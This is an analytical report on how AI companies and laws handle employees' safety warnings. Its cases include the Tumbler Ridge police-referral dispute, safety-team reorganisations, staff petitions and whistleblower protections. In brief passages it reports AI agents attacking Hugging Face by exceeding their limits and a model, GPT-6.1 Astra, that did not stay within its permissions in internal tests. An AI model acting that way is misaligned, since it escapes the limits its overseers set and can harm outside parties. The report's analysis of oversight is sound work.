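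Reports differ on who decided not to contact the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, says that about a dozen employees discussed the messages and some urged senior managers to contact the police, but management decided against it. Fortune (2026) also cites the Journal, but says the dozen employees themselves made the decision. Managers therefore overruled staff who had seen the evidence in The Decoder's account, while in Fortune's a minority lost an argument among colleagues.

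The victims' families and others have sued. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes their allegation that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The plaintiffs say that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He says that the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no part. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but has no direct knowledge of it.

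According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the plaintiffs say two employees who had reviewed the account recommended calling the police. This matches the Journal's report that staff wanted to alert the authorities.

OpenAI says the case didn't meet its threshold for telling the police, which was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The attack came eight months later, so it wasn't imminent in June in the ordinary sense of the word. A correct warning could fail to meet this standard, just as it could fail to provide the proof that NASA's managers wanted from Thiokol.

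There are good reasons for a high threshold for reporting users to the police. Many people write violent fiction or say things they don't mean. If one in 500 users whom reviewers considered a credible threat went on to attack somebody, reporting all of them would send the police to 499 people who never would have attacked anyone. Users who expect to be reported may also stop telling a chatbot things that would have prompted it to refer them to help. According to Infobae, OpenAI has also told the court that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

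If the managers accepted the reviewers' estimate of the danger but believed that privacy outweighed it, they overruled the reviewers without discounting their view. If they played down the danger because a report to the police would look bad, they discounted it. We can't tell from the attack which they did, because a reasonable decision can still turn out terribly. OpenAI's records of other recommendations to call the police would be more helpful, because they would show how often managers refused and whether they refused more often when a report was likely to attract publicity.

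Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that a judge has ordered the release of chat logs on 8 December 2026. The logs may show how alarming the messages were, but probably not what managers said about them. OpenAI is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about its policies and dealings with the user, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

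Since the attack, Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, and the company says it has strengthened how it assesses and escalates threats. Its policy is therefore closer to what the employees who wanted to call the police had argued for.

### Computing power and reorganisations

Executives can also weaken future warnings without rejecting any particular one, by reorganizing the staff who raise them or giving them fewer resources. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on resigning in May 2024 that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month, saying it would integrate the work across its research groups.

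The promise could be read as 20% of the computing power OpenAI had at the time or 20% of whatever it had later. If a company's computing power triples, 20% of the old total is less than 7% of the new one. Researchers who remembered a promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing would then feel cheated by managers who thought they were keeping their word. Leike's complaint shows that the team had too little computing power for its plans. But almost every group at an AI company wants more chips, so the complaint doesn't show that executives were reacting to anything the team had said.

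OpenAI broke up another group, its mission alignment team, in February 2026. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that a spokesperson attributed this to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company and said the team's six or seven members would do similar work elsewhere in OpenAI. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist (Çıtak, 2026) but had left by August.

OpenAI denies a report that it disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relays the Financial Times report that the company dissolved the team in July 2026. The Financial Times said that senior members had moved to other teams to handle risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in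 ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), adding that the leaders of research on cybersecurity, on biological and chemical risks and on AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026) added the denial to her article, *OpenAI preparedness team*, a day after publishing it.

The two descriptions may differ less than they seem to, because specialists in separate groups can share a boss without working as a team. Whether they are still called the Preparedness team matters less than whether they see a model early enough to test it properly and whether one of them can delay its release.

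Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs. Critics fear that the team will lose access, independence and the ability to detect threats. The move could have an ordinary purpose, since people who set rules for AI products need to work with lawyers and policy staff. It could also make the team more independent of the researchers whose models it reviews. But staff who no longer work beside those researchers may hear about new models later, and their new managers may care more about how a warning sounds to the public.

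Moving safety staff into product teams, as OpenAI says it has done with some of them, carries the opposite risk. They hear about plans early, which Ali and colleagues' interviewees said made their advice much more useful. But each may now be as outnumbered in meetings as the lone dissenters in Stasser and Titus's groups, and the manager who rates them may also be responsible for the release date.

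None of these reorganisations is good evidence on its own that managers discounted safety staff's views, because companies of this size also reorganise sales and engineering. OpenAI was also losing senior commercial staff in August 2026. Comparing the year before each reorganisation with the year after would give better evidence. If safety staff kept the same share of computing power and delayed about as many launches, the change was probably administrative. A fall in both would suggest that their warnings had less influence, whatever the managers intended.

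### Warnings that companies acted on

In 2026 some objectors inside AI companies had more success, and their minority view was unusually visible. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition to slow AI development. They included 394 OpenAI employees, a tenth of the company or less if its staff had not shrunk from the roughly 4,000 it had in 2025.

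The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the general idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside assessors inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to accepting outside assessors. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

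Employees who wanted slower development won agreement in principle and a promise of more outside scrutiny. Neither company promised to slow down alone. That may be reasonable, since it could fall behind, but executives still accepted the least demanding part of the proposal first. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, which gave employees a reason to doubt even that part.

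It is also hard to tell how much the petition contributed. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which gave executives their own reasons to worry. Curi adds that executives were adapting to a political backlash, and that once regulation seemed inevitable, companies tried to shape it instead of only resisting it.

Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, warning that AI could kill everyone. Several colleagues who still worked there then endorsed his concerns, which Curi calls a remarkable show of solidarity. Their support matters because outsiders can easily dismiss a former employee as disgruntled, while current employees risk their jobs by speaking out. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity had vested. Advice is free to give in Morris's model, but a warning that costs its author a fortune is good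 evidence that he is sincere, though not that he is right.

Amodei's essay appeared within days of the resignation, so Coxon may have prompted it, but a proposal involving outside assessors and other companies probably took longer than that to prepare. Curi's article, published about three weeks after the resignation, doesn't mention any penalty for the colleagues who supported him. That is encouraging, but three weeks is too short a time to be sure, as Chatterjee's much longer dispute with Google shows.

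OpenAI employees also say they influenced the company's politics. According to Curi, Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI acknowledges a lot of internal debate but says its policy ultimately depends on what it sees in its own technology. Both sides have an interest in their version, because researchers want to look influential and executives want to look in charge.

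These researchers have bargaining power because they are hard to replace, not because their arguments are good. The most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep such people. Somebody who reviews flagged accounts is much easier to replace. If executives listen to a researcher because she might leave, they may be giving her view more weight than its evidence warrants and the reviewer's view less.

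Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped a public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its permissions. Executives acted on bad news from their own staff before any customer had come to harm, and without any known public campaign. This may not have been a case of dissent, however, because the executives may have agreed with the testers as soon as they saw the results.

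### What separates the two groups

The table lists the advantages objectors had in each case. Its last column shows what the company stood to lose by acting on the warning, as far as it could have known at the time.

| Warning | Who objected | Evidence | Public before the decision? | Cost of acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overruled** | | | | |
| Challenger | Thiokol's engineers, two of them persistently | Damage after one cold flight, and engineering judgement | No | A delay of hours, or of months if 53°F became a rule |
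| GPT-4o update | Some expert testers | An impression | No | A delayed update |
| Tumbler Ridge account | Some of about a dozen employees | Chat logs, and reviewers' judgement | No | A call to the police, and less privacy for users if such calls became common |
| **Heeded, at least partly** | | | | |
| Pacing petition | More than 1,000 employees | Arguments about future systems | Yes | Modest for outside assessors, very large for a slowdown |
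| Coxon's resignation | One researcher, then several colleagues | An insider's account | Yes | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No known individual | Internal test results | No | A planned public release |

The overruled objectors were few, worked in private and relied on judgement they couldn't quantify. Among those who were heeded, the petitioners had many people on their side and the Astra testers had results. Publicity helps to explain the petitioners' success but not the testers', because the testers' case reached the press only after OpenAI had decided.

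The warnings that managers overruled did not always ask for more than the ones they heeded. Two of the overruled requests would have been easy to grant once. Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, and telling the police about one account takes a phone call. Managers may have feared setting a precedent. Mulloy worried that a 53°F rule might prevent launches until April. If a few testers' unease were enough to stop one update, it might stop many others. Managers who think this way can refuse a small request because they treat it as a much larger one. An objector might do better to ask explicitly for a single exception, although a manager who has granted one will find the next harder to refuse.

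These patterns are only suggestive, because the six cases were chosen for being well known. Suppose that executives act on 180 of the 200 serious warnings they receive in a year, and that one of the 20 they overrule ends in visible harm. The public would hear about that disaster, perhaps about none of the 180 warnings that worked, and nothing about the other 19 that executives overruled, some of which were probably false alarms. Successes can be overrepresented too, because a company preparing to sell shares or trying to avoid regulation has reason to publicize that it held back a dangerous model.

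OpenAI's two launch decisions are the most comparable, since both concerned how a model behaved, and between them the company promised to let such problems block a launch. The outcomes may have differed because OpenAI kept its promise, or because the later model could do far more damage, the Hugging Face attack had just shown what happens when agents exceed their limits, and this time the tests had gone badly. We would need another case like April 2025, when testers had only an uneasy feeling and all the numbers looked good, to find out whether OpenAI now listens to them.

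## What has been tried to protect dissent, and whether it works

OpenAI's promise to let testers' impressions block a launch is one of many attempts to give objections more weight. Others change how managers rate staff, how meetings run, who can stop a decision, and what an employer risks by retaliating. Researchers have tested some changes to ratings and meetings. There is much less evidence on separate authority to stop decisions, reporting channels and laws, and most of it comes from single cases and the wording of rules.

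### Changing how managers rate staff

Castilla (2015), in *Accounting for the Gap*, studied a remedy for double standards in pay at a large private company with almost 9,000 employees. Women, ethnic minorities and people born abroad had been receiving smaller merit rewards than US-born White men with the same rating, job and manager. The gap shrank after the company made managers accountable for their reward decisions and let senior managers see how rewards differed between units.

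There was no comparison company, so another change at the same time might explain part of the improvement. The remedy also addressed how ratings were turned into pay, not how the ratings were set. If a manager lowers a tester's rating because she opposed a launch, a check like this would show that her bonus matched her rating.

Accountability can also increase conformity, as Prendergast and Topel warned. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), who reviewed experiments on accountability, concluded that people think more carefully when they expect to justify their reasoning to someone whose opinion they don't know, but tend to adopt that opinion if they know it. A committee that reviews ratings should therefore ask managers for their evidence before giving its own opinion of the employee.

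The rating scale matters too. In *Scaling Down Inequality*, Rivera and Tilcsik (2019) studied a university that switched from a ten-point scale to a six-point one for students' ratings of their teachers. In the most male-dominated subjects, men had received higher ratings than women on the ten-point scale, but the gap disappeared on the six-point scale. Rivera and Tilcsik then gave students an identical lecture transcript, randomly varied the teacher's sex and the scale, and found a similar result. They argue that a ten suggests brilliance, which people more readily attribute to men, and a six doesn't. The shorter scale probably left the stereotype intact but gave students less opportunity to express it. Meta already uses four ratings and Google five, so they have little to gain from a shorter scale.

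Evaluators can also agree on criteria before they know whom they are judging. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to choose a police chief. When the male candidate had street experience and the female candidate had formal education, participants treated street experience as more important. They gave education more weight when the man had it than when the woman did. This bias disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the candidates' sex.

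A company could do the same for safety staff by writing down its criteria for good testing in January, such as results that colleagues can reproduce and tests that cover the main dangers. In December, the manager would have to rate a tester on those criteria, even if her warning had delayed a product he cared about. This would also help testers get credit for prevention, because none of the criteria require a disaster. However, Uhlmann and Cohen studied hiring decisions about strangers. A manager who has worked with a tester all year can still interpret "reproducible" strictly for her and loosely for another tester.

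### Changing the meeting

Many companies appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against a plan whether or not she agrees with it. This should help a group that would otherwise settle on its first preference without discussing what only one member knows. It also protects the devil's advocate from blame, since she was told to object.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had one of three kinds of devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas than any of the others. One of the three advocates held the view she had been told to argue, and the group knew it, but she was still less useful than someone who simply disagreed. In a companion experiment from the same year, people who heard a devil's advocate put more of their effort into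 finding support for what they already believed.

If these results apply to launch meetings, a manager who introduces a worried tester as "our devil's advocate for today" may weaken her case, even if he means to protect her. He would do better to find out who actually objects and invite that person. When nobody objects, an appointed critic may still be better than none. Schwenk (1990) combined earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone.

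An easier change is to collect everyone's written opinion before the most senior person speaks. In Prendergast's yes-men model, a researcher can't slant her report towards her manager's view if she doesn't know what he thinks. This only works if the manager hasn't already made his view obvious, and he usually has by the week of a launch.

### Giving objectors separate authority

NASA went further after it lost the space shuttle Columbia and its crew in 2003. During the flight, engineers had asked for pictures of the damaged wing, and managers had turned them down. The accident investigation board recommended a technical authority that would be responsible for technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Under the arrangement NASA eventually adopted, a project's chief engineer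 works with the project manager but also answers to the agency's engineering leadership, so the project manager can't end an argument about safety by lowering the engineer's performance rating.

NASA also created a formal dissent process. An employee can accept a decision, disagree but support it, or register a formal dissent. If she dissents, she and her opponents jointly write down which facts they agree on, where and why they differ, and what each recommends. The document goes to the next level of management. If she disagrees with the answer, she can appeal to higher levels, up to the head of the agency.

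This addresses two of the failures before the Challenger launch. Mulloy told his superior that Thiokol had raised a concern and withdrawn it, which he couldn't have done if a joint document had gone up the chain. It would also have been harder for Mulloy's office to waive a launch restriction six flights in a row if someone outside it had controlled exceptions. The nuclear regulator's non-concurrence form similarly stays with the file, but the objector's supervisor writes part of it.

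The best-known test of NASA's new arrangements came in 2006, before a flight of the shuttle Discovery. The agency's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both went on record against launching because foam might break off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to their objections and decided to fly. Neither man appealed, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, and Scolese later served as NASA's acting administrator.

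Griffin therefore knew the objectors' views in full when he overruled them, and their careers didn't suffer. But both were among the most senior people at the agency, so the case is weak evidence of how a junior engineer would fare. A single safe flight doesn't show who was right, either. I know of no study that compares the quality of NASA's decisions with and without the process.

The equivalent at an AI company would be a head of testing who reports to the board, sets the launch conditions and is the only person who can waive them. Since 2024, OpenAI's board has had a safety committee that can delay a release. This helps only with warnings that reach the committee, and the staff who write those warnings still report to ordinary managers.

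### Company reporting channels

A reporting channel lets an employee go around a manager who ignores her. She files a concern, someone outside her team investigates, and a policy forbids retaliation against her. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies how their channels worked. Nobody has checked the companies' answers, which appear below.

| | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive a report | A board member, the compliance, legal or HR departments, an outside party, or an authority | The HR department or an authority |
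| Can investigators start without management's approval? | Yes, even if the report concerns senior managers | No |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection | No |
| Whom the policy protects | Current employees and contractors | Current employees |
| Deadlines for a reply | None | None |
| Stated penalties for people who retaliate | Yes | None |

On paper, OpenAI's channel is much stronger than xAI's. At xAI, an employee with a complaint about management needs management's permission for an investigation. But neither policy sets deadlines. If OpenAI takes six weeks to consider a warning about a model due out in two, it can release the model before anyone has read the evidence and still comply with its policy.

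OpenAI and xAI both say they prohibit negative performance reviews as retaliation. OpenAI also prohibits excluding someone from meetings or information, one of the subtle penalties that insiders told AIWI they expected. xAI did not list this prohibition. Neither company reported a documented procedure for investigating retaliation claims, so an employee who thinks her rating fell because of a report may not know who would examine her claim or what evidence would count.

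The main objection to OpenAI's arrangement is the legal team's conflict of interest, which Transformer pointed out. If a tester reports that a model helps users make a weapon, a lawyer may want to limit what the company puts in writing, while the tester needs the company to investigate thoroughly and keep records. OpenAI can reply that employees may go to a board member or an outside party instead, but this answers the objection only if those recipients investigate for themselves rather than forward everything to the lawyers.

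The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it. It also promised a route to the board for reports about that executive, which avoids the conflict of interest in having executives handle complaints about themselves. But the process covers only breaches of the policy, and an employee may well think the policy itself is too weak. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish a full whistleblowing policy, which would make it the second major AI company to do so, after OpenAI.

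Judging whether these channels work requires knowing how many reports each company receives, how it resolves them and what happens to the people who made them. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, has asked companies to publish these statistics, but OpenAI had not committed to doing so when he spoke to Transformer. Even with these figures, a low number of reports would be hard to interpret because it can mean few problems or little trust, as at the nuclear regulator. It would be more informative to track employees' performance ratings for two years after they make a report.

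### Outside assessors as a second route

An employee who distrusts every internal channel may prefer to talk to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on her employer. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff employee-like access, and in October OpenAI made arrangements with several organisations, including METR and Redwood Research.

In principle, an employee can tell an assessor what worries her, and the assessor can use his access to check it and then raise the finding with executives as his own. Because the warning no longer comes from her, she is less likely to face retaliation, and executives are less likely to discount it on the suspicion that she always objects. This also helps with the problem of proof in Morris's model, since an assessor who has read the test results can confirm what she saw.

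How much of this benefit staff get in practice depends on the limits on sharing. Anthropic bans discussing model architectures with METR, so an employee might be unable to explain a concern like Korbak's and Balesni's, that a new design hides a model's reasoning. OpenAI restricts Apollo Research's contact with unlisted employees, which removes most of the benefit for someone who wants to avoid her manager's attention.

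Assessors also depend on the company, which can decline to renew their access. An assessor who expects this may soften a report for the same reason an employee would. California's new AI law does not protect assessors from retaliation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on outsiders. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes its measures, including internal and external auditors, as voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A company couldn't replace these evaluators for being difficult, but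 most of the bill's measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it passed. External auditors and government evaluators will hear employees' concerns only if employees can safely approach them.

### What the law protects

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a breach of the law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* and the "Right to Warn" letter both point out that many serious dangers from AI don't involve breaking any law. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) partly fills this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

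SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and forbids them to mislead the public about those risks. Because breaking these rules is now illegal, any employee can report a violation with legal protection. The act also protects a smaller group, employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

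"Catastrophic" is a demanding standard. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large. Most of the warnings in the disputes at AI companies wouldn't count either. Beiermeister's concern about teenagers and erotica falls outside the definition, as does a concern that a user might attack a school.

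Critics also object that the act covers only employees. According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but late amendments removed them. Companies often use contractors to test models for dangers, so the act excludes some of the people most likely to find faults. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* adds that the act's many qualifications will make lawsuits slow and expensive.

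LawAI's reading that SB 53 protects people who speak up before harm occurs is more convincing than the Public Press's claim that it doesn't. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one and protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. But the employee has to estimate how many people might be hurt, and may keep quiet if unsure that the number is above 50.

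Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the Public Press two reasons for the limits. He said that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly, and that the companies were worried about their trade secrets.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel. The company must give the person who used it monthly updates and tell its board about reports and responses every quarter, so the board hears about concerns that executives might have preferred not to pass on. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but the act protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. If she reported a hunch and her name leaks, the act may not protect her.

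The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is less than 1% of the stock pay OpenAI gave its average employee in 2025. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat to the company.

European law covers more people. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives who might face retaliation. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Workers can also go straight to the authorities. The report must concern a breach of EU law, which since August 2026 includes breaches of the EU's AI Act. That act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a tester who believes her company skipped the assessment can report it without predicting how many people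 might die.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the US Congress, would create similar protection nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with members of both parties. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it hadn't decided within 180 days, ask for a jury trial. An employee who won would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation. No employment contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration.

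| | SB 53 and existing California law | EU directive and AI Act | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, but only those with safety duties for catastrophic risks that break no law | Employees, contractors, former staff, applicants and others | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Any breach of the law, or a catastrophic risk | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, weak security, or failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" |
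| Whom they can tell | Public authorities, or people in the company who can act | The company or an authority, and the public in limited cases | Public authorities, Congress, or people in the company who can act |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Not passed |

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider the federal bill's wording its main strength, because courts have applied the "substantial and specific danger" standard to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. In June 2026, Grassley and a Democratic colleague proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September,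 and it was still pending on 5 November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but the bill has already stalled despite support from both parties.

Like California's law, the federal bill wouldn't protect someone who takes a concern only to an outside assessor or a journalist. Neither would therefore protect Balesni for sending his proposal to Greenblatt, though either might protect him for raising the same danger with a board member.

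### How much an employee must prove

Employers usually have more than one reason for a dismissal, so the outcome of a case often depends on what each side has to prove. Under a "but for" standard, the employee must show that she probably would have kept her job if she hadn't spoken up. Under a "contributing factor" standard, she must show only that her report played some part in the dismissal. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

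In a hypothetical case, an engineer opposed a launch, later broke a rule on sharing documents, and was dismissed. She has shown that her objection, which the law protects, played some part in the dismissal. The table shows who wins, depending on how likely the court thinks the company was to dismiss her for the breach alone. Courts don't attach a number to the "clear and convincing" standard, so the 75% used in the table is an assumption.

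| Chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway | "But for" standard | "Contributing factor" standard |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | She wins | She wins |
| 60% | She loses | She wins |
| 90% | She loses | She loses |

The difference is in the middle row, which probably covers many real disputes. The contributing-factor standard also puts the burden of proof on the employer, which holds the records. OpenAI or Google would have to produce evidence about other employees who broke the same rule, evidence that outsiders have not had in any dismissal so far.

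California uses the contributing-factor standard, including for claims under SB 53, and the federal bill borrows it from a law on airline safety. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a whistleblower suing under a financial law with the same standard didn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. A manager who sincerely thinks he is punishing disloyalty can therefore still break the law. Since *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), people who complain about race or sex discrimination have had to meet a stricter "but for" standard under federal law. An employee who reports a safety breach and complains of discrimination in the same email could face a different standard for each.

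Under all of these laws, an employee has a claim only if she has been penalized. A tester has none if an executive thanks and promotes her but gives her report a quarter of the weight it deserves and launches the model. Thiokol's engineers would have had no claim on the night before the Challenger launch, when their managers had done nothing to them except ignore their advice. SB 53 comes closest to covering this, because a company that disregards a warning may also be breaking its own published safety plan, and an employee can report that. Otherwise, the law can't make managers believe a warning, though it can make employees less afraid to give one.

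### What protection costs

Protecting dissent should lead to more warnings, and some of the additional ones will be wrong. Suppose staff at a company raise 30 serious concerns a year, of which six are correct. After the company introduces a safe channel, they raise 100, of which 12 are correct. The company learns of six more real dangers but also gets 64 more false alarms. If each false alarm delays a launch by two days, the company loses about 21 days for every extra danger it finds. That is a short delay for catching a model that attacks other companies' computers, but a long one for catching an awkward tone. The share of warnings that are correct also falls from 20% to 12%, which makes each one less persuasive, and managers may start to discount everything raised through the channel as they would warnings from a habitual objector.

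Legal protection for disclosures could also expose sensitive information. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's employees. Public warnings about a dangerous ability could help people who want to copy it. Federal law already lets an employee reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. This protection doesn't clearly cover reports of dangers that break no law. An employee who reports such a danger to California's attorney general might be safe from dismissal but still worry about being sued for revealing trade secrets.

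Employers also fear that weak employees will raise objections to protect their jobs. Since 2024, California has presumed retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected reports, and the employer must then give a legitimate reason. As with the timing of OpenAI's dismissals, a frequent objector's punishment will often fall soon after a report by chance alone. Someone who makes such a report about once a month has a 95% chance of having made one in the 90 days before an unrelated dismissal, compared with 22% for someone who reports about once a year. A record of poor work makes the presumption fairly easy to rebut, but a cautious manager may keep a bad tester to avoid the argument. Criteria agreed in January would help here too, because they would give the manager evidence of poor work that doesn't depend on what the tester objected to.
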